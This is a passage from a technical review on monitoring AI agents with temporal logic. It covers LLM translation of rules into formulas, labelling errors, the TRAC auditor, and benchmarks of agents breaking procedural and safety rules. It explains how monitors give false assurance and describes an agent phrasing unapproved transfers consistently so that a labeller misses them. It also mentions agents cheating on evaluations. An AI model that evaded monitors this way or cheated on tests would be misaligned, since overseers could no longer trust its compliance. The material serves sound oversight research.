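Drivers may pass on the right in dense traffic. Esterle and colleagues define traffic as dense when at least N other vehicles are within a distance r, but they found no established density values that an automated car could use. If five other vehicles are within r, the run above is legal with N = 5 and illegal with N = 6.

Courts sometimes supply a number that a written rule leaves out. The regulations require an overtaking driver to be "substantially" faster than the other vehicle, and courts have set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues use the same value for cars because they found no other value.

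A rule can also depend on physical assumptions. German drivers must keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a system for checking the decisions of automated vehicles, gives a formula for this distance, which can be rearranged as:

d = v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + v·t

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, a and b are their maximum braking rates, and t is the rear vehicle's reaction time. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second and the reaction time is half a second. If both can brake at 8 m/s², the required distance is 15 metres. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² and the rear car still at 8, the required distance is about 26 metres. A car 20 metres behind obeys the rule under the first assumption and breaks it under the second. Esterle and colleagues note that the maximum braking rate has no clear definition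 and may change with the road surface.

With *pass_right* as an abbreviation for the forbidden pattern in the passing formula, the overtaking rule and its exceptions become:

G ( (¬*dense* ∧ ¬*town* ∧ ¬*special_lane*) → ¬*pass_right* )

*Town* covers multi-lane roads in built-up areas, except motorways. *Special_lane* covers acceleration, deceleration and diverging lanes, some of which have further conditions. For example, a driver in a deceleration lane may pass slow or stationary traffic only at a "moderate speed", which again has to be defined as a number. The exceptions are inside G, so each one suspends the rule only at the steps where it applies.

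The regulations have separate exceptions for dense traffic and for slow or stationary queues. Esterle and colleagues treat them as one, arguing that the two mean essentially the same thing if overtaking means passing. Their combined exception depends on how many vehicles are nearby, and the speed of the queue no longer matters. They also ran their rules on a public dataset of recorded traffic, which helped them find errors in how they had defined their propositions.

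### Rules that conflict

On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way. But where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in one at a time, which is called the zipper merge. The regulations do not make the zipper merge an exception to the right of way, and Esterle and colleagues consider the two rules contradictory. A driver whose lane is ending may not force the merge, and after an accident both drivers often share the blame.

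An oracle that enforces both rules could report a violation whichever car goes first. An engineer can resolve this by making one rule an exception to the other, but this settles a question the regulations leave open. Another solution is a rulebook, which *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes as a priority ordering of rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, uses a rulebook for objectives such as avoiding pedestrians, staying within the drivable area and keeping clear of other vehicles. If avoiding pedestrians has the higher priority, a car that leaves the road to avoid a pedestrian ranks above a car that stays on the road and hits one. The rankings depend on the chosen priorities, as a compliance score depends on its weights.

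### Specification patterns

Many rules share the same few logical forms. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published a catalogue of such forms, called specification patterns, in 1999. Three of them cover many common behavioural rules:

| Pattern | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | G ¬p | The agent never pays a blacklisted supplier. |
| Precedence | (¬p) W q | The agent makes no transfer before approval. |
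| Response | G (p → F q) | The agent eventually pays every invoice. |

A pattern can apply to only part of a run. For example, the rule against transfers from a frozen account is an absence pattern that applies after the freeze. The overtaking rule is also an absence pattern, with a short sequence of events in place of p. Other rules combine patterns. The Virginia driving code combines response with until when it requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle and remain stopped until it has passed.

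Patterns save work, but the engineer still has to choose the right one. "Payment follows approval" could mean that every payment needs an earlier approval (precedence) or that every approval leads to a payment (response). If the manager approves an invoice and the agent never pays it, the run satisfies the first reading but violates the second.

### Translation by language models

Language models can do some of the work of turning written rules into formulas. *TR2MTL* (2024) used them to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic rather than plain linear temporal logic, which cannot express durations. Most studies, however, use linear temporal logic.

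Researchers can score these translations by using a parser to check whether a formula is well formed and a solver to check whether some traces satisfy it and others violate it. Testing the formula's meaning usually requires a reference formula known to be correct. A program looks for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other, and the translation counts as correct if no such trace exists. Comparing the text of the two formulas isn't enough. For instance, the payment rule's forms with O and with W look different but are equivalent, while changing W to U gives a different rule.

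A translation system can produce well-formed formulas that often have the wrong meaning. The output of the system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) was well formed in 93.7% of cases but equivalent to the reference in only 27.8%. Other studies report much higher accuracy, partly because they use newer models and easier sentences. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o on requirements from two aerospace systems. In *NEUROSTAR* (2026), Saha, Woodlief and colleagues tested newer models on short instructions for robots, after removing ambiguous and faulty items.

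| Material | Translator | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| Test set of *NeuroNL2LTL* | GPT-4o with five examples | 14.7% |
| Same test set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples | 15.4% |
| Same test set | NeuroNL2LTL | 27.8% |
| 112 aerospace requirements | GPT-4o without examples | 43.8% |
| Robot instructions | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 with five examples, average | 93.4% |
| Same robot instructions | NeuroSTAR | 96.4% |

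NeuroSTAR, built by Saha and colleagues, asks two language models for two formulas each. It finds traces on which the formulas disagree, asks a language model which traces fit the original sentence, and uses the answers to revise the formulas. On the robot instructions, it scored 8.3 percentage points higher than AdaRule, the best earlier system. But it scored only 3 points higher than its underlying models did when given five examples, so most of its advantage over AdaRule didn't depend on the extra steps.

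The benchmarks contain errors. In one of the four that Saha and colleagues audited, 76% of the test items also appeared in the training set. Others contained ambiguous instructions, such as an order to go first to A, then to B, and stay there. The reference formula for that instruction allows the robot to visit B before A, although "first" suggests otherwise. Saha and colleagues removed 60 such ambiguous pairs, or 31% of the items in the two affected benchmarks. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that another benchmark includes a requirement that isn't comprehensible English.

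High scores on short instructions may not carry over to legal texts. Saha and colleagues had four translators formalise the robot instructions, which average 9 words, and the sections of the Virginia driving code, which average 273. All four agreed on the meaning of 86.7% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the legal sections.

Translation difficulty depends on more than the length of the sentence. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested models on 1,475 formulas. The models failed more often when the formula was larger, had more deeply nested temporal operators or needed a larger automaton. Sentence length had a less consistent effect. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a requirement rated as hard that every model translated correctly, because its wording closely matched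 the structure of the logic. It also describes a wrong formula that resembled a correct condition-and-response rule, so a quick reading could easily miss the error.

### Where the 24.8% to 34.2% figure comes from

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models translate descriptions of planning problems into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Without examples, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases and solvable problems in 94.4%, but its output matched the description in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model, Gemma 2 27B, matched it in 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations by language models on this benchmark are semantically correct, but these figures are the results of two particular models, not a general range.

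The benchmark also doesn't measure translation into temporal logic. Each answer describes a starting state and a goal, such as which blocks are on a table and how a robot should stack them, but contains no rule about the order of events along the way. Zuo and colleagues count an answer as correct if its starting state and goal match the reference, and they list temporal problems as future work. Many errors were also specific to PDDL. The models often added object types to domains that did not use them, and accuracy rose considerably when the scoring ignored this mistake.

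### Testing the formula

A new rule usually has no reference formula to compare the translation with, so people have to judge it another way. Saha and colleagues generated the shortest trace that each formula forbids and asked whether the original rule forbids it too. If it doesn't, the formula is wrong.

They applied this test to 108 sections of the Virginia driving code. NeuroSTAR produced a final formula for 107 of them, one of which allowed every trace. Two authors judged the shortest forbidden trace for each of the other 106, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 89 traces, or 83.9%. This percentage is not the share of correct formulas, because a wrong formula can also forbid a trace that the law forbids.

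A single trace may not reveal the mistake in the payment rule (¬*transfer*) U *approved*. On finite traces, this formula forbids two one-step runs. In one, the agent makes a transfer without approval, which the company's rule also forbids. In the other, nothing happens, which the company allows. NeuroSTAR chooses at random between equally short traces, so it would have an even chance of revealing the mistake.

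The test is also poor at finding formulas that are too weak. Saha and colleagues present NeuroSTAR's formula for the emergency-vehicle rule as an example of its strengths. With shorter names for the propositions, it is:

G ( (*siren* ∧ ¬*officer*) → F ( *stopped* ∧ ((*stopped* U *clear*) ∨ G *stopped*) ) )

*Siren* means that an emergency vehicle is approaching with its lights and siren on, *officer* means that a police officer is directing traffic, and *stopped* means that the driver has stopped at the edge of the road, away from any junction. *Clear* means that *siren* is false or *officer* is true. Saha and colleagues use F to express that the driver must pull over as quickly as conditions permit, but F sets no deadline. A driver could ignore an ambulance and park at the roadside ten minutes later, and the formula would still hold. Checking the shortest run that the formula forbids would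 not reveal the missing deadline, because in that run the driver never pulls over, which the law also forbids.

A formula can also pass review because it leaves the difficult part to the labelling function. One section of the code describes several kinds of aggressive driving, including speeding and following too closely. NeuroSTAR reduced it to G ¬*aggressive* because its 352 propositions, generated by a language model, lacked the necessary detail. The shortest trace this formula forbids is one step of aggressive driving, so a reviewer would have little reason to reject it, but it gives a tester no way to recognise aggressive driving. Saha and colleagues identify missing propositions as the main limitation on this material, and some rules may not reduce to any list of propositions.

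Asking the user about several traces can catch more errors. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that keeps every formula up to a certain size that is consistent with the user's answers so far. The program takes two of these formulas and finds a trace that satisfies only one of them. The user then says whether that trace is acceptable, and each answer eliminates at least one formula.

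In their example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. One candidate formula requires only that some delivery come after each pickup. To test it, the program shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects the run, which eliminates that formula. A traffic lawyer could similarly accept or reject the run in the overtaking table.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas. When the program compared all the remaining candidates, it identified every formula, asking fewer than seven questions on average after an initial set of ten labelled traces. The answers came from a simulated user who always knew the right formula, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would answer incorrectly. The method can't find a formula that is larger than the size limit or needs a proposition that isn't on the list.

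Another test checks a new formula against a set of existing restrictions. In *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, Li, Tian and Zhong (2025) require every trace that satisfies the new formula to satisfy the restrictions too. If a program finds a counterexample, a language model revises the formula and the program checks it again. They applied this method to 50 driving tasks with one restriction. Before revision, 98% of the formulas failed the check. None of the final formulas did, because the system outputs only formulas that pass. It produced an output for 36 of the 50 tasks, and Li and colleagues judged 88% of those outputs consistent with the original instructions.

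Revising a formula until it passes can remove part of its meaning. In the worked example, the car must first drive straight for 200 metres, but the final formula requires only that it either eventually does so or never does, which is true of every run. The check also can't detect errors in the restrictions, and it accepts a formula that no run can satisfy, because such a formula has no counterexamples.

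Solvers can detect formulas that are always true and formulas that are never true. Checking each part of a formula separately would have exposed the empty requirement about the 200 metres. Evaluating a formula on recorded runs can also show whether it holds only vacuously. But most wrong formulas are true of some runs and false of others. In experiments with *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86.2% of the outputs were well formed, satisfiable and not always true. Only 27.8% were correct, so at least 58% passed all three checks but had the wrong meaning.

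### False assurance

A monitor can evaluate a formula correctly and still give wrong verdicts about the rule the formula is meant to express. Dantas and colleagues use the term "false assurance" for cases where a checker reports no violation although the behaviour is unsafe. Formulas that are too weak are often harder to notice than formulas that are too strict, because they raise no alarm in the runs they wrongly accept, while overly strict ones raise false alarms that someone may investigate.

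Suppose a company wants a fresh approval for every payment, but a translator writes G (*transfer* → O *approved*), which allows the agent to reuse an old one. A tester records 299 independent runs, and in each one the agent gets approval for the first of two invoices and then pays both. The monitor correctly reports that all 299 runs satisfy the formula, so the tester concludes with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. That conclusion holds for the formula, but the agent broke the company's rule in every run, and recording more runs would not reveal the mistake.

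## How are events recognised in free text?

A correct formula still gives wrong verdicts if the labelling function gets its propositions wrong. Classical monitoring can usually take the labels for granted, because a simulator reports a car's speed as a number and a call to a payment tool has a name that a program can match. Alamdari and colleagues mention a customer-service rule for which this isn't enough: the agent must always greet the customer warmly and give its identification number before continuing the conversation. As a formula, the rule is short:

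(¬*business*) W (*greeted* ∧ *identified*)

Here *business* means the agent is dealing with the customer's request. A program can search a message for the identification number, but deciding whether "Hi, what's the problem?" is a warm greeting takes interpretation.

In their framework, the labelling function uses the whole history up to the current step, since a single message may contain only part of the evidence. "Yes, go ahead" is an approval only if the previous message asked for one. The customer-service agent might greet the customer in its first message and give its number in the second. If *greeted* is true only at the step with the greeting, the propositions for the greeting and the number are never true together, and an agent that followed the rule fails. The labelling function therefore has to keep each proposition true for the rest of the conversation once it becomes true.

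### Code, classifiers and language models

Code is usually the best choice for labelling events when it can do the job. It needs almost no compute, it gives the same label for the same input, and an engineer can inspect it. But code does badly on free text. For example, a search for the word "approve" wrongly counts "I can't approve this" as an approval and misses "fine by me".

A classifier must be trained on human-labelled examples for each proposition, and it may do worse on text unlike those examples. It usually produces a score, and the engineer chooses the threshold above which the proposition counts as true. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives (reports of events that didn't happen) but more misses (events that happened but weren't reported).

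A language model can label text given only a description of the proposition, perhaps with a few examples, and it can take earlier messages into account. But each label takes computing time, and the model may label the same text differently another time. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando describes language models as good at recognising patterns but error-prone and without formal guarantees.

CAISI, an AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used language models to look for cheating in its evaluations because it had too many transcripts to review by hand. Its prompts listed the known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, and added a category for anything else. A definition of "warm greeting" would need similar examples. An engineer can also combine methods, using code to detect *transfer* and a language model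 to detect approvals that arrive by e-mail.

### TRAC: labels from a model, order from a formula

TRAC, the auditing algorithm of Alamdari and colleagues, gives the language model only the labelling and uses progression to check the order of events. At each step:

1. The agent receives an input and produces an output.
2. The labelling function determines which propositions are true.
3. Progression rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy.
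4. If the formula has changed, TRAC saves the input, output, labels and leftover formula as part of a "witness".
5. TRAC reports whether the run has violated the rule, satisfied it or left it undecided.

An auditor can use the witness to find the label behind a reported violation and check that label against the log. If the labelling function missed a violation, the witness may have no entry for it, because the formula may not change at that step.

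Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if its labelling function is perfect, meaning that it assigns every relevant proposition and no incorrect ones. If TRAC then reports a formula as violated, no continuation of the run can satisfy it, and if TRAC reports a formula as satisfied, no continuation can violate it. The theorem does not bound the number of wrong verdicts when some labels are wrong. A perfect labelling function may not exist for judging whether a greeting is warm, because two careful people can disagree about the same sentence.

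### The auditing experiment

The experiment used three simulated environments in which agents act through text:

- In Trucks, from a planning competition, the agent delivers 20 packages with one truck. There are 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1 and loading package 1 at most once.
- In a TextWorld cooking game, the agent prepares a meal under four rules. One requires it to examine each item in the step after taking it.
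- In ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, the agent uses a thermometer under five rules. One requires it to measure a substance's temperature before putting the substance in a box.

The logs came from several language-model agents whose instructions included the rules, but who sometimes broke them. Alamdari and colleagues compared four ways of auditing these logs. The first was a language-model judge that received the log and the rules in English and reported which rules each action broke. The second judge also received one to three examples for each rule. The third received these examples and a list of the propositions that were actually true at each step. The fourth was TRAC with a language model as its labelling function and a reset after each verdict.

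They scored each method over 40 runs with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported results that are right) and recall (the share of actual results that the method reports). For example, a precision of 90% and a recall of 60% give an F1 score of 72%. Their calculation counts correctly identified satisfactions as well as violations, so the score alone doesn't show how many violations a method missed.

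TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Even with small labelling models, it outscored the largest models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges both missed violations and flagged compliant actions. Giving them the true propositions did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that much of their difficulty was in applying the rules to a sequence of events rather than in recognising the events.

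The language models labelled individual propositions with the following accuracy:

| Labelling model | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

In Trucks, more than a fifth of the labels were wrong for every model, yet TRAC still did best. Many wrong labels are harmless, because a label affects the verdict only if a rule depends on it at that step. For example, whether a storage area is free matters only when the agent loads or unloads a package. The error rates were nearly identical for very different models, which suggests a common cause, possibly the prompt. It asks whether an action satisfies a proposition, but no single action shows which storage areas are free.

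### Does the answer key favour TRAC?

The correct answers came from running TRAC itself on perfect labels that code extracted from the simulators. For a clear rule about order, this is less circular than it sounds, because with correct labels progression computes what the formula means, and any other correct algorithm would find the same first violation.

The reset is harder to defend because, as with the frozen account, it can erase history that a rule still needs. If an agent is allowed to load package 1 only once and loads it three times, TRAC reports the second loading but not the third. However, the judges' prompt requires them to treat every action as done for the remaining steps, even if it broke a rule. A judge that follows this instruction will report the third loading, and this correct report will be scored as a mistake against the answer key. The problem arises only in logs where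 an agent repeatedly breaks a rule that depends on history.

The judges also had to interpret the English rules, whereas TRAC started from finished formulas. A program translated the Trucks rules and people translated the others. Where a formula didn't quite match the English, the judges could lose points but TRAC could not. A company using TRAC would have to write the formulas itself, and the experiment doesn't measure the errors this would introduce.

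All the rules could be expressed in linear temporal logic, so the scores don't measure performance on rules that no formula adequately captures. This biases a general comparison of methods for auditing agents, but it matters much less when deciding which method should check the order of events. The order rules in Trucks came from the planning competition, so Alamdari and colleagues did not write them to suit their method.

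A more important limitation is that code could label every proposition in the experiment perfectly. The answer key required this, but it means a tester with these logs would not need a language model as a labelling function. The results are good evidence for using a program to check the order of events, though not that a language model can recognise an event such as a warm greeting.

The judges also had a larger task. In Trucks, a judge received the whole log and all 27 rules in one prompt, while the labelling model considered one action at a time. None of the judges checked the rules one by one or ran code, although a short script could check most of these rules. Some of TRAC's advantage may therefore come from splitting up the task. For future work, Alamdari and colleagues list monitors that language models write as code.

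Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) propose another division of labour, FormalJudge, in which language models break a requirement into small constraints for formal checking. They present formal verification as the way for one probabilistic system to supervise another without inheriting its failures. This can only be a partial solution if a language model also decides whether the basic facts hold.

### Judges on artificial traces

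A second set of tests removed the labelling problem. Alamdari and colleagues generated traces in which each step was a sentence naming a random animal, shape, colour and number. A language-model judge had to decide whether the whole trace satisfied a rule. Half the traces did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The simple rule was F (a ∧ X F b), meaning that event a must occur and event b must occur at some later step. The complex rule allowed 16 alternative sequences of events, all ending with the same event.

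| What increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models began to decline at about 10 steps and fell almost to guessing, while frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models declined too, and smaller models fell to guessing |
| Number of rules, from 1 to 20 | Smaller models declined markedly | Frontier models declined too |
| Number of objects described at each step | Smaller models declined, while frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models declined too |

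Alamdari and colleagues did not run TRAC on these traces because it makes no mistakes on such rules when the labels are correct. The traces also grew longer as the gap increased, so the judges' decline may come from the length rather than the gap. In the test of several complex rules, the gap was about 23 steps with one rule, 117 with five and 40 with twenty, so some of the decline between one rule and five may come from the longer gaps.

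Rewording the rules did not reliably help, even when the prompt included the formula. One informal version was that after a square appears, a fox should not appear until a circle does. This wording is ambiguous about whether a circle must appear. The formula uses the strong until, so a trace with a square but no fox and no circle violates it, though many readers would accept that trace under the informal wording. The precise wording required a circle to appear.

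All the models listed for these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, so the accuracy figures may not hold for newer judges. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* that scoring only the outcome can hide flaws in a model's reasoning. The tests on artificial traces score only the final answer, so a judge could get some of them right for the wrong reason.

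### How labelling errors add up

Suppose a rule forbids an event throughout a run, and the labelling function wrongly reports that event in 1% of steps, independently at each step. A 100-step run that broke no rule passes only if all 100 labels are right, which has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. The monitor therefore flags about 63% of such runs. Limiting this to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per step, or about 0.005% for 1,000-step runs.

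If violations are rare, most flagged runs will contain no violation. Suppose 50 runs out of 1,000 contain one forbidden event each, and the labelling function also misses 10% of real events. The monitor flags about 48 of these 50 runs, some of them only because of a false positive at another step. It also flags about 602 of the 950 clean runs, so only about 7% of flagged runs contain a violation.

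A person can remove the false alarms by checking the steps the monitor flagged, which in this example means about 1,045 labels instead of all 100,000. This check would still miss about five real violations that the monitor did not flag.

The effect of a labelling error depends on the form of the rule:

| Rule | Errors that can cause a false alarm | Errors that can hide a violation |
|---|---|---|
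| G ¬*blacklisted* (never pay a blacklisted supplier) | False *blacklisted* at any step | Missed *blacklisted* |
| F *report* (send a report at some point) | Missed *report* | False *report* at any step |
| (¬*transfer*) W *approved* (no transfer before approval) | False *transfer* before the approval, or missed *approved* | False *approved* before the transfer, or missed *transfer* |
| G (*invoice* → F *transfer*) (pay every invoice) | False *invoice* after the last transfer, or missed last *transfer* | False *transfer* after the unpaid invoice, or missed *invoice* |

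A false positive can occur at any step where the event is absent, but a miss can occur only when the event happens, so false positives matter more as runs get longer. They can make the monitor too lenient as well as too strict. If an agent never sends a required report, a labelling function with a 1% false-positive rate per step will still detect one in 63% of 100-step runs, and those runs will pass.

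The payment rule has a similar weakness. If an agent makes an unapproved transfer at the 50th step, there is about a 40% chance that the labelling function has already reported a false approval. That false approval makes every later transfer pass the check too. Under the stricter rule that each transfer needs a fresh approval, only a false approval since the previous transfer can hide a violation. If there are five steps in which one could occur, the chance is about 5%.

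Missed events cause more false alarms under rules that require frequent responses. The cooking agent has to examine each item right after taking it. If it does so 20 times and the labelling function misses 2% of the examinations, the monitor has a 33% chance of flagging this compliant run.

These calculations require the false-positive rate and the miss rate of each proposition, so a tester needs to check a sample of labels by hand. Overall accuracy is not enough. If transfers occur in 1% of steps, a labelling function that never reports a transfer is 99% accurate but misses every one.

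With these rates, the tester can correct a count of violations. Suppose a monitor flags 150 of 10,000 steps for a forbidden event, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. If v is the true share of steps with the event, then

0.015 = 0.9v + 0.01(1 − v)

which gives v ≈ 0.56%, or about 56 real violations. If the false-positive rate were 1.5% instead, the same equation would give none. The estimate is therefore only useful if the tester knows the false-positive rate precisely.

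### When errors are correlated

The 63% figure assumes that errors are independent. A labelling function that is wrong at every step in one run out of 100, and never wrong in the others, would have the same average error rate of 1% but flag only 1% of clean runs.

Correlated errors are also harder to remove. If three labelling functions each have an independent false-positive rate of 1%, a majority vote reduces the rate to about 0.03% per step, and the monitor flags about 3% of clean 100-step runs instead of 63%. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote does not reduce the rate. The similar accuracies in Trucks are a reason to check for shared errors before relying on a vote between models.

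When the labelling function's misses are correlated, it can overlook a whole series of violations. Suppose a run contains five forbidden events and the function misses 10% of such events. If the misses are independent, the probability that it overlooks all five is 1 in 100,000. If the agent words all five the same way, so that the function overlooks either all of them or none, the probability is 1 in 10. An agent that always calls an unapproved transfer "settling the balance" might pass hundreds of tests this way.

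### Carrying uncertainty through the formula

A monitor could keep the labelling function's uncertainty instead of rounding every label to true or false. Suppose an agent transfers money after receiving two e-mails that have a 70% and a 60% probability of being approvals. With a threshold of 50%, both count as approvals and the monitor reports no violation. If the monitor keeps the probabilities and treats the e-mails as independent, the chance that neither was an approval is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. But if both contain the same ambiguous phrase, their labels may be right or wrong together, and the chance could be as high as 30%. The monitor therefore needs an assumption about how the labelling errors are related.

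The monitor also needs well-calibrated probabilities, so that labels given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Even then, a run with 100 independent 1% chances of a forbidden event has a 63% probability of containing at least one. The monitor can report that probability accurately, but it needs better evidence to determine whether a forbidden event occurred.

Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace each true-or-false label with an opinion. An opinion divides a total weight of 1 between belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and also has a base rate, the probability assumed before any evidence. With r observations for a proposition and s against it, and the usual setting for a yes-or-no question, the weights are:

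- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. With 49 observations on each side, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. Given a base rate of 50%, the expected probability is 50% in both cases, so a single probability would not distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. The monitor combines opinions over time and uses thresholds to turn the result into a verdict. An engineer could require high disbelief and low uncertainty before the monitor reports a violation.

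Adding up evidence across steps works well for a lasting fact, such as an obstacle on the road, because each camera image adds evidence about the same obstacle. It is riskier for separate events. Suppose each of the first 99 steps provides 20 observations that the agent is obeying a rule, and the 100th and last step provides 20 that it is breaking it. Adding up all the observations gives a belief of about 0.99 that the agent always obeys, although disbelief at the last step alone is about 0.91. The formal definition of "always" in Herd and colleagues applies the violation threshold to the accumulated evidence, so evidence from the earlier steps can outweigh the violation. Their explanation of the definition applies the threshold to each step, which could detect the violation.

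Herd and colleagues' logic also has no past operators and no until operator, which they leave for future work, so it cannot express "no transfer before approval" for runs of arbitrary length. They illustrate the logic on a simple example, so its performance on the logs of language-model agents is still an open question.

*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) uses probabilities to predict whether a run will satisfy a rule when a three-valued monitor would report "inconclusive" forever. Its monitor attaches a confidence score to each prediction. The method guarantees that the prediction will eventually be correct and that confidence will then grow without limit. It addresses uncertainty about how the run will continue, so it does not correct an event that the labelling function has misread.

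## What have these oracles found in language-model agents?

Elkoussy and Perez largely avoided the labelling problem by testing agents that act only through tool calls, which code can label reliably. They used the logs to find which kinds of rules language-model agents break.

### The AgentLTL benchmark

Each task in their benchmark describes a procedure in words, and the agent has to carry it out with a set of tools. The tools are synthetic arithmetic functions with uninformative names, such as tool_c, which multiplies a number by three and adds one. In one recorded run, the agent requests a list and gets 8, 2 and 46. It applies a second tool to each number, gets 11 each time, and passes the three results to a third tool, which adds them to get 33. A program carries out the same procedure to produce the correct answer and a reference trace, then derives the temporal-logic rules from that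 trace.

The tasks come from twelve templates built from loops, branches, lists and combinations of these. Each template has five difficulty levels, which usually lengthen the task without changing the procedure. In the list templates, for example, the list grows from three numbers to seven. The reference traces contain between 2 and 50 calls. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models, ranging from 26 billion to a trillion parameters, and ran each model 360 times in each setting.

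The rules belong to six layers, and each rule's weight in the compliance score depends on its layer:

| Layer | What the rules require | Weight of each rule |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | The agent takes the prescribed branch and avoids the forbidden one | 2 |
| Stated arguments | Calls use the values given in the task description | 1.5 |
| Whole sequence | All calls in the reference trace occur in that order | 4 |
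| Pairs | One particular call comes before another | 3 |
| Counts | The agent calls each tool the right number of times | 3 |
| Exact arguments | All arguments are right, including those computed from earlier results | 1 |

### Right answers in the wrong order

Without any intervention, every model did worst on checks of the order of the whole sequence and second worst on checks of the order of pairs. The table shows the share of checks each model passed in four of the layers.

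| Model | Whole sequence | Pairs | Counts | Exact arguments | Compliance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.2% | 76.2% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 0.909 | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 68.6% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 94.4% | 0.874 | 43.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% | 60.3% | 93.2% | 95.7% | 0.831 | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29.2% | 48.9% | 94.3% | 94.8% | 0.789 | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.3% | 31.2% | 95.0% | 96.1% | 0.735 | 94.4% |
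| Gemma-4-26B | 11.1% | 14.4% | 87.2% | 83.0% | 0.617 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% | 24.9% | 86.4% | 68.1% | 0.596 | 55.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly, although it rarely made all its calls in the prescribed order. It ranks second of the seven models on answers alone but fifth on compliance.

Some of these order violations may be harmless. The rule for the whole sequence comes from one reference trace and fails if a single call is out of place. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of the violations to shortcuts, such as making several calls in parallel when the procedure lists them one after another. In the run with the numbers 8, 2 and 46, an agent could make the three middle calls at the same time and still get 33. The same shortcut would be dangerous if the payment agent sent the approval request and the transfer at the same time. The benchmark measures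 how closely an agent follows a prescribed order, but not whether a departure from that order matters.

Qwen3-Next-80B has the opposite profile, with a compliance score of 0.874 but only 43.3% correct answers, possibly because some templates leave part of the arithmetic to the agent. One requires the agent to keep a running total in which odd results count twice, so it could make every call correctly and still get the total wrong. On another template of this kind, Gemma-4-26B had a compliance score of 96.5% but answered only 6.7% of the tasks correctly. Across all 84 combinations of model and template, the correlation between compliance and correctness was 0.60.

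### Household robots: instructions, plans and actions

A tool call usually does what its name suggests, but a robot can follow a sensible plan and still knock something over. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, tested embodied agents, which control a body in a physical or simulated world. Their agents did household tasks in simulation, under rules such as these:

- While the oven is on, no paper towel may be near it.
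- If the agent turns the oven on, it must eventually turn it off.

They checked each agent at three levels. At the interpretation level, a language model translated the safety rules from English into linear temporal logic, and a program tested whether each formula was equivalent to a reference. At the planning level, the model wrote a list of high-level steps, and a program checked the list against the formulas before the agent acted. This check can show whether the plan includes turning off the oven, but not how close the paper towel will be, because the plan contains no distances.

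For the trajectory-level check, the agent carried out each task five times in a simulator. A program merged the runs into a tree, in which runs with the same beginning shared a trunk, and checked the tree with computation tree logic. The oven rule becomes AG (*oven_on* → AF *oven_off*), where A means "on every branch". The tree contains only the sampled runs, not every possible one. For this rule, the tree passes exactly when each of its runs would pass on its own. Using a tree mainly saves time, because the program checks shared steps only once.

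| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans without violations | Plans safe and successful | Runs without violations | Runs safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 73.9% | 67.7% | 53.6% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 84.6% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 76.3% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 88.8% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

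All four models broke far more rules in simulated runs than in plans. Zhan and colleagues trace many of these violations to the low-level details of an action, such as the coordinates where the agent puts an object down, and to controllers that carry out movements without safety checks of their own. In one example, a phone ended up on a stove.

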